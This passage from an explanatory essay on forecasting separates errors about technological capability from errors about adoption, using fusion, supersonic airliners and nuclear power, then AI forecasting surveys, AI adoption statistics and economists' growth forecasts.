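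P(works) = P(funded) × P(works if funded) + P(not funded) × P(works if not funded)

Suppose planners give their project a 70 per cent chance of working with full funding and a 5 per cent chance without it. If the chance of full funding is only 20 per cent, the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 18 per cent. Even if the planners are right about the 70 per cent, anyone who relies on that figure alone will greatly overestimate the project's chance of success.

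Supporters of almost any failed project can also say that it needed more money. This excuse is most believable when the planners named the sum in advance, as the fusion planners did in 1976 and Bhabha did not. The reference path in the 1976 plan would have cost about $60 billion in 2020 prices. According to American Affairs, Smil puts the total cost of fusion research from 1950 to 2020 at $200 billion. Governments therefore spent a great deal on fusion, but because the spending was spread over seventy years, it does not show that a concentrated American effort would have failed.

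Doubts about adoption can also help cause a capability error by ending a project's funding. For example, Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner partly because critics expected it to be noisy and unprofitable.

### Better rivals, regulation and lack of will

A review in American Affairs contrasts two explanations for slow progress outside computing. Smil emphasises physical limits. The density of computer circuits grew by about 35 per cent a year for fifty years, while crop yields, transport speeds and energy efficiency improved by only 1 or 2 per cent a year. The investor Peter Thiel blames social causes such as regulation and bureaucratic science, and the reviewer sides with him.

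Airships illustrate the reviewer's case and its limits. The *Graf Zeppelin* flew 1.7 million kilometres without injuring anyone on board. The *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36 people, and cinemas across America showed the film. The *Hindenburg*'s designers had planned to use helium, which does not burn, but an American law prevented them from getting it, so they used hydrogen. The reviewer accepts that better aeroplanes would eventually have ended the airship's main business anyway. Fear and regulation probably only made this happen sooner.

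Nuclear merchant ships and Concorde also attracted few customers, mainly because they had better rivals. Lack of will does not explain their failure, since governments paid to build both.

Regulation explains more about nuclear power stations. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Some builders had to redo work in the middle of construction because safety rules had changed, according to Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?*

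Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the effect of regulation on the cost of one component, the containment building that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. They attribute about 30 per cent of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures that slowed work on site. The full effect of regulation was probably larger, because redesigns caused roughly another 30 per cent and some of those had safety aims. Bad management also mattered. Interviews with workers suggested they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of problems such as missing tools and overcrowded work areas. The containment building accounts for only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so these percentages may not hold for the rest of the plant.

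Opinions about the effect of regulation don't always follow the expected political lines. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* observes that, among American progressives, opponents of nuclear power say regulation made it expensive, while supporters say regulation made little difference.

Defenders of regulation can reply that many rules deal with harms that buyers would otherwise impose on other people. Supersonic passengers save a few hours, while people on the ground put up with noise and sometimes broken windows, as they did in Oklahoma City. If airlines had had to compensate everyone they disturbed, fares would have risen. The noise was a real drawback of the technology, whether or not the government banned it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that some nuclear rules came from experience, though it says nobody knows whether the increase in regulation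 was worth its cost.

Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. The U.S. Department of Transportation now calls the ban on supersonic flight over land outdated, because new ways of flying can keep the boom from reaching the ground. The FAA aims to replace the ban by mid-2027. After that, firm orders for supersonic airliners should rise sharply if the ban was the main obstacle, but change little if the main obstacle was cost.

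Lack of will is the hardest explanation to test, because people can say that nobody wanted a technology enough whenever one is neglected. Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* argues that engineers already know how to build a supersonic airliner, and blames politics and established business interests. At a conference in 1986, FedEx, Northwest Airlines and McDonnell Douglas talked as if they were ready to start on an airliner that would fly at five times the speed of sound, but none of them built one. Such enthusiasm is even weaker evidence of demand than an airline's option to buy a Concorde. Lack of will explains more about small lunar bases, for which governments were the only likely customers.

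### Warning signs at the time

The American supersonic transport programme continued despite repeated warnings. When Kennedy proposed it in 1963, he warned that engineers might not solve the technical problems, that the aircraft might be uneconomic, and that its sonic booms might disturb the public too much. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, all three fears had come true by 1969. That year President Nixon commissioned two reviews. Officials on the first doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets, and found that Concorde, the foreign rival that had prompted the programme, was also in trouble. Outside experts on the second recommended ending the contracts. Nixon continued the programme anyway, and his administration tried to keep both reports confidential.

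Another clue was how people behaved when they had money at stake. Boeing used its own money to develop the 747, but objected to paying even a quarter of the cost of its supersonic airliner. The *Savannah*'s operator rented the ship for a dollar a year, so its willingness to run the ship was little evidence of what other owners would pay.

Forecast dates that keep moving are also a warning sign. In both 1947 and 1960, the nuclear aircraft was expected to fly in about five years. The American Affairs reviewer defends optimistic promoters, citing the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people attempt creative projects only because they underestimate the difficulty. Such optimism may be good for invention, but it is also a reason to distrust promoters' dates.

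High prices and sceptical experts are less reliable signs of failure, because successful technologies had them too. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, is supposed to have said in 1943 that the world might need five computers. Our World in Data could trace the remark back only to 1965, but notes that it could have been true at 1943 prices. A better sign is whether the cost can fall. Computer makers found ways to make each calculation far cheaper, but Concorde's designers could do much less about the drag that raised its fuel costs.

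### Brooks's rule of thumb

In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, proposed judging new technologies by how much practical experience people have with them. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology’s Commercial Success*, he writes that anything not yet demonstrated in a laboratory is a long way off, and anything that exists only as a prototype is still distant. A technology may arrive fairly soon if people already use versions of it on a large scale and it needs only gradual improvement, but it will still fail if nobody wants it.

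| Forecast | Experience at the time | Brooks's rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power, 1955 | No controlled fusion | A long way off | No power station yet |
| Nuclear flight, 1947 | No aircraft reactor | A long way off | Never achieved |
| Machines able to do any human job, 1960 | Programs for narrow problems | A long way off | Not fully achieved by late 2026 |
| Colony in orbit, 1974 | No lunar mine or rotating habitat | A long way off | Not built |
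| People on the Moon, 1952 | Rockets without crews | A long way off | Landing 17 years later |
| Concorde sales, 1967 | Military jets; airliner prototypes under construction | Distant | In service nine years later, with few sales |
| Nuclear merchant ships, 1950s | Naval reactors and ordinary ships | Perhaps fairly soon, if wanted | Worked, but few wanted them |
| US nuclear power, early 1970s | Commercial power stations | Perhaps fairly soon, if wanted | A twelfth of the forecast |

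The rule works well for the capability errors at the top of the table. It would have been too pessimistic about the Moon landing and the atomic bomb, because the US government was willing to spend enormous sums to achieve them quickly. American scientists tested the bomb less than three years after Fermi's first chain reaction. Brooks does not say how many years "a long way off" means, which makes the rule hard to refute and of limited use for predicting dates.

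Applying the rule also takes judgement about which experience is relevant. Brooks considered electric cars and reusable rockets fairly easy because engineers had decades of practice with most of the parts. Companies have since sold millions of the cars and flown the rockets hundreds of times. He was more cautious about the Hyperloop, a proposed passenger system in near-airless tubes, because nobody had put all the parts together, although no single part seemed impossible. He expected self-driving cars to spread slowly, starting in restricted areas, which is roughly what happened. He also expected them to need their own lanes, but they now share ordinary streets with human drivers.

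The rule is weakest on adoption because it gives no way to predict whether people will want a technology. American utilities already had years of experience with nuclear power when the government made a forecast that was twelve times too high. Brooks gives a similar example from computing. Engineers had fully defined IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, by 1996 because the old system was going to run out of them. The target date for switching was 2012, but the old system still carried 99 per cent of traffic in 2014. The new system worked, and Brooks saw no obvious obstacle to its use.

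## How recent AI forecasts have erred on capability and on adoption

Forecasters in the 1960s expected machine intelligence decades too soon. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake about tests of AI capability, giving low odds to results that arrived within a few years. Forecasts of adoption have been more mixed. Some promoters promised robotaxis and AI workers years too early, but businesses have predicted their own use of AI quite well, and AI revenue has grown faster than expected.

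### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

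Three questions were about standard tests for language models. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine, and QuALITY has questions about texts several thousand words long. A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

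| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A single surprise of this size would prove little, and the four results were not independent, because they all came from rapid progress in language models. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. Each group in effect made one large mistake about those models, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger. AI has since improved further, and at the 2026 Olympiad two Chinese companies' systems scored full marks, as AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" (July 2026).

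The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median expert had forecast 600,000 and the median superforecaster 320,000. Both technologies already worked in 2022, so the errors were about cost and deployment. This fits the idea that people underestimate capability and overestimate adoption, but the comparison is between different technologies and covers only a few questions.

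Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run for about three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up, according to the institute, of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

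Some of the panel's capability forecasts already look too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Such a small test is an unreliable measure of progress, but the median expert had expected that score to take five more years.

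The median expert on the panel also gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. An expert who gave 60 per cent for 2040 would presumably have given a much lower figure for 2026, although the early solution does not make the 2040 forecast wrong.

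The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey on how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the evaluation group METR had put the record at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

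Panellists have raised their forecasts of how important AI will be. They rated it on a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

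LEAP's experts still expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later than AI company leaders do. LEAP defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. This implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which is lower than the median date alone suggests.

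Under this definition, a system can cost up to five times as much as human labour and still count as AGI, so AGI could arrive well before it costs as little as human labour.

### LEAP's scenario question

One LEAP question described three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios covered what AI could do, not how many people used it. An ability counted only if it was reliable and cost no more than a professional's salary, which is close to the strict definition of "works".

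The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but its question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert could answer 23 per cent because they were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid", in which case that scenario would be sure to lose, or because they saw a 23 per cent chance that everyone would choose it and a 77 per cent chance that nobody would. The institute accepted the point and corrected its wording.

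Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, which could have pulled people's answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened. In that scenario, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in mathematics, but it solved several famous ones in 2026. Bouchard has a better case on household robots. The slow scenario had them making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on the site Metaculus did not expect such robots until mid-2032. To find out whether the scenarios influenced the answers, the institute would have to give some panellists a different set.

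### Self-driving cars, radiology and agents

Some well-known AI forecasts were far too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. This was a capability error, because in 2020 Tesla's cars still needed a driver to watch the road and take over. The company did not carry paying robotaxi passengers until June 2025, and those rides still had an employee in the car.

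Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened driverless taxis to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Four years later, self-driving vehicles made only 0.27 per cent of American rideshare trips. A 2020 forecast that driverless taxis would soon be common would have been wrong mainly about deployment, because Waymo had to pay for expensive cars and enter one city at a time. It would also have been partly wrong about capability, because the cars could drive only in areas the company had prepared for.

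LEAP's median expert expects self-driving vehicles to make 20 per cent of rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expects 8 per cent. The self-driving share would have to double about once a year for six years to reach 20 per cent.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2021 some programs matched specialists at single tasks, such as finding signs of cancer in breast scans, but none could interpret the full range of scans a radiologist sees, let alone do the rest of the job. If Hinton's forecast was about replacing radiologists, it was wrong about capability. He later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. On that narrower reading he was partly right about capability, and hospitals' slow adoption matters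 more. Hospitals had to fit each program into their existing systems and decide who was responsible for its mistakes.

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. Capability was still a serious limit in 2025, and as late as April 2026 the best model METR had measured could reliably complete software tasks of only about an hour and a half.

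Adoption has become a larger part of the problem as agents have improved. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a worldwide survey of organisations by the consultancy McKinsey. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Capability alone does not explain the difference, since smaller companies can buy much the same agents. Large companies may, however, have more work that suits agents.

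Some forecasts from AI companies were only about capability. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, a deadline that is still a year away.

### Access, use and reorganised work

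Estimates of AI adoption vary widely because they measure different things. For the official US figures, the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". By that definition, 3.7 per cent of businesses used AI in autumn 2023 and 5.4 per cent in February 2024, according to Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024). The share had reached nearly 10 per cent by September 2025. It rose to 17.3 per cent when the bureau widened the question to cover any business function.

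It has risen steadily since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the survey results, gives 25.0 per cent for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026. The bureau had changed the question again in October, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) attributes this to an executive order. The result barely changed, from 24.6 per cent just before the new wording to 24.2 per cent just after it. Larger businesses use AI more, and by early October the average over six surveys was 40.7 per cent for those with at least 250 employees.

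The Census Bureau's figure is much lower than some others. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares it with a survey of executives, which found that 78 per cent of American workers were at firms that used AI in November 2025. Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size, because large firms are more likely to use AI and employ more people. But when the bureau's economists weighted their own survey by employment, the figure for the following winter rose only from 18 to 32 per cent (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Weighting therefore explains about a quarter of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in sampling, questions and respondents.

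Surveys measure how much workers use AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) tracks the share who use it for their jobs, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the share of working hours that involve it.

| Measure of adoption in the US | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a firm that uses AI | 78% of workers | November 2025 | Allen |
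| Business used AI in the past two weeks | 25% of businesses | November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Uses generative AI for work at all | 45% of workers | Spring 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Used it for work in the past week | 39% of workers | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| Used it for work daily | 12% of workers | November 2025 | Allen |
| Hours worked with its help | 6.3% of hours | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |
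| Hours it saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% of hours | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |

A forecast that most American workers would have AI at work by 2026 was right if it meant that their employers used AI somewhere, but wrong if it meant that the workers used it themselves. Even executives who use AI may not use it much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries and found that they used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

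None of these figures measures how many organisations have changed the way they work. The best clue comes from McKinsey's survey, in which 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided not to buy some software because AI coding tools could help them build it themselves. That is a real change in how companies operate, but the respondents are not typical. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*).

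### How the adoption forecasts have done

Businesses have been good at predicting their own use of AI six months ahead. At the start of 2025, according to Allen, about 9 per cent expected to be using it by the summer, and about that many were. The following winter 22 per cent expected to use it within six months, and between 20.6 and 21.8 per cent did so from mid-May to July. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows an expected share of between 20 and 23 per cent in the first months of 2026. By November the actual share was 25 per cent. These forecasts were easier than most because the businesses were describing their own near-term plans.

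Revenue is another measure of adoption. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a forecasting survey for 2025 were about right on capability tests but underestimated growth in AI revenue. Revenue can grow quickly even if most people use AI very little. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment.

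In LEAP's main adoption forecast, which covers the whole workforce, the median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of US working hours in 2030, up from 4.1 per cent in November 2024. Members of the public expect 10 per cent. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* quotes the experts' forecasts for earlier years as 4 per cent in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2027, so the 6.3 per cent measured in spring 2026 is roughly what they expected.

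If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach about 13 per cent by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it will reach about 23 per cent. The experts forecast 18 per cent, halfway between the two.

AI's capabilities only partly predict where people will use it. Researchers have scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that some of these scores explain about half of the variation in use between occupations. One common method predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do, perhaps because they handle private records and mistakes can have serious consequences. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI about twice as much as predicted.

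The scores are even less informative about individuals. Within most occupations, some workers use AI and others do not, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that people need time to learn what it is good for. Employers matter too. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large differences in use between the United States and Europe, and links them partly to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

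## Whether forecasts of AI's economic effects turn on capability or adoption

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy range from a barely measurable gain to growth of 30 per cent a year. Economists mostly give the low figures, and people who work on AI mostly give the high ones. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares published forecasts and concludes that the two groups disagree about how capable AI will become. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveys both groups and concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about what capable AI will do to the economy. Someone who wants a better growth forecast should study AI's capabilities if the first paper is right, and give more attention to adoption and other economic questions if the second is.

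### Forecasts from 0.07 to 30 per cent

Most of the economists' forecasts that Cunningham collected have AI adding 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most of those by AI insiders have it adding 3 to 30. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. Others come from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the bank Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the research group Epoch AI.

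| Forecast | Growth a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points extra | Firms automate 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points extra | Firms eventually automate 23% of the tasks AI could affect |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points extra | Most businesses have already adopted AI |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | About 18% in total | AI can do every task within 20 years |
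| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 30% in total | AI can do most tasks within 20 years |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because some measure productivity and others output. The Goldman Sachs figure is also conditional, because it covers the ten years after widespread adoption. The bank noted that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough.

Acemoglu's forecast combines capability and adoption in one multiplication:

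productivity gain = tasks AI could affect × share firms automate profitably × saving in labour cost × labour's share of all costs

He took 20 per cent for the first factor, 23 per cent for the second and 27 per cent for the third. Multiplying these by labour's share of costs, about 57 per cent, gives a gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years. The first factor is mainly about capability, while the second depends on cost parity and adoption.

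| Tasks AI could affect | Share automated profitably | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 23% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 15.4% |

Capability and adoption matter about equally here. Raising either to its maximum multiplies the gain by four or five, and raising both multiplies it by 22. Forecasters using the same formula can also disagree widely. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into it and got 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

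Even the bottom row is only 1.4 per cent a year, less than half the lowest insider forecasts. The formula treats AI as a way to cut the cost of existing work. Korinek and Suh instead suppose that machines can eventually do everything workers do. Labour then stops being scarce, because a firm that wants more of it can build more machines. In their model, output grows about ten times as fast as before and wages fall by about 85 per cent. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes Epoch's model, which also allows fast growth once AI automates enough work. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect 30 per cent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

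Cunningham concluded from his comparison that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." AI Frontiers' May 2026 article *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap to three questions, the first being which jobs AI can automate. Disagreement about capability explains the jump from 1.5 per cent to 18 or 30 fairly well, because the highest forecasts assume machines that can do nearly everything. It explains less of the range from 0.07 to 1.5, where forecasters also differ on how many firms will use AI and how much they will save.

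### What 69 economists expected

Published forecasts rarely separate capability from adoption, so Karger and colleagues asked about each. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3 per cent of the invited experts finished it. Only two of the economists came from the list of famous names. The researchers weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited.

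Participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios like the LEAP panel's. They then forecast the economy under each scenario.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming AI can do | About half of one-day jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | Better than any human |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
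| Median GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Median share of working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

With no scenario specified, the median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year, barely more than the 2.4 per cent of the previous five years. Economists expected much better AI but an ordinary economy. Even with AI that beats every freelance programmer, the median economist expected people to use it in less than a quarter of their working hours. (That share could also stay low if AI replaced workers, since nobody would be working the hours it took over.)

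### Dividing up the variance

To find out why the growth forecasts vary, Karger and colleagues combined the economists' probability distributions and divided the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into a part from differences between scenarios and a part from the range of outcomes within each scenario. They then divided each part into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

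They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. A gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance, and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent otherwise. B gives it a 10 per cent chance, and expects growth of 6 per cent if it happens and 2.4 per cent otherwise. Both are also uncertain about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points under rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise.

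Their average growth forecast, weighted by the probability each gives the scenario, is 7.6 per cent under rapid progress and 2.24 per cent otherwise, a gap of 5.36 percentage points. A and B differ by 30 percentage points on the chance of rapid progress, so their disagreement about AI changes expected growth by 0.3 × 5.36, or 1.6 points. The variance of two equally weighted numbers is the square of half the difference between them, here 0.65, which is 11 per cent of the total variance of 6.05.

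Now suppose that A and B disagree just as much about AI, but each thinks rapid progress would add only one percentage point to growth. A then expects 3 per cent instead of 8, and B expects 3.4 instead of 6.

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | A and B, large effect of AI | A and B, small effect of AI | The 69 economists, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 73.8% | 78.7% |
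| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 5.5% | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 78.4% | 18.2% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 10.7% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

A and B disagree mainly about AI in the first example and mainly about economics in the second, although each assigns the same probabilities to AI progress in both.

The real economists resemble the second pair. Disagreement makes up 16.4 per cent of the variance in their forecasts, and nearly all of that disagreement is about growth within a given scenario. Most of the variance arises because each economist was very unsure what growth would be. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) repeated a claim that about 5 per cent of the variance reflects disagreement about AI's capabilities, but nearly all of that 5 per cent is economists'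 own uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

### Why disagreement about AI counts for so little

The share due to the scenarios is small mainly because economists think capability has little effect on growth. When there are two possible outcomes, the variance between them is:

*p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

Here *p* is the probability of rapid progress and *d* is the extra growth it brings. The economists' average probability was 0.14, and their median forecasts put *d* at about 0.97 percentage points. The result is 0.11, or 5 per cent of the total variance of 2.23, which matches the published share. For the scenarios to explain half the variance, with nothing else changed, economists would have to expect rapid progress to add about 4.2 points to growth. The finding that capability barely matters therefore depends on the economists' estimate of how much rapid progress would add to growth, which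 could be wrong.

Karger and colleagues also merged the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, although economists disagreed most about how likely slow progress was. A quarter of them gave it a probability of 16.8 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 per cent or more. The merger does not change the conclusion, because moving 43 percentage points of probability, the difference between those two figures, from moderate to slow progress lowers expected growth by only about 0.26 points. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the moderate scenario alone ranged from 2.2 to 3.0 per cent.

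Timing is a more serious problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast ends at the beginning of that year, so the most capable systems might arrive too late to affect it. The forecasts for 2045–49 avoid this, and disagreement about the scenario still accounts for only 0.3 per cent of their variance. But two economists who both assume slow progress until 2030 can expect very different AI in 2050, and their disagreement would count as economic even if it were entirely about capability. One economist wrote that AI would be equally capable by 2050 in all three scenarios.

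The researchers acknowledge that the scenarios were also ambiguous. Each one combined office work, creative work and robotics, so two people could picture different machines in the same scenario. Some of the 16.1 per cent may therefore be hidden disagreement about AI. The researchers think the effect was limited, because participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

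As in the LEAP survey, AI counted as having an ability only if it matched humans on cost and reliability, so the scenarios already specified whether AI would reach cost parity. Under the loose definition of "works", disagreement about when AI would become cheap and reliable enough would have counted as economic disagreement. Because the strict wording excluded that source of disagreement, it is more striking that economists still disagreed so much about growth.

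It is less clear that they disagreed about adoption in particular. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists who expected modest growth cited slow and uneven adoption, but also ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. An economist who forecasts low growth because of trade wars may still expect firms to adopt AI quickly.

The survey is a weaker test of Cunningham's claim than it appears, because he was explaining the gap between economists and the most optimistic insiders. The survey included only 27 people from the AI industry, and Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10 per cent when they pooled the forecasts. The cap greatly reduced the influence of forecasts of 18 or 30 per cent on the result.

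But the answers of the AI experts who did take part support the researchers' conclusion, because they differed from the economists' more on the consequences of rapid AI progress than on its likelihood. The experts' median probability of rapid progress was 15 per cent, not far above the economists' 10. If it happened, they expected growth of 5.3 per cent a year in the late 2040s, while the economists expected 3.5.

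In the February 2026 LEAP survey, the median economist gave rapid AI progress a 20 per cent chance, twice as much as in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5 per cent. This shows that economists can be much more optimistic about AI and forecast the same growth. Because the samples differ, it does not prove that economists changed their minds about AI without changing their growth forecasts.

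None of this shows which forecasts will turn out wrong. If every economist gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance and it happened, they would all have underestimated it, but their disagreement about AI would still be zero. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made this kind of shared mistake about AI capability, and forecasters could make one about adoption just as easily.

### The case for slow diffusion

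Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the fullest case that adoption will determine how quickly AI affects the economy. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its capabilities improve quickly. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each stage has its own limits on speed. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives an example from programming, where the language model is a method, the AI code editor is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters.

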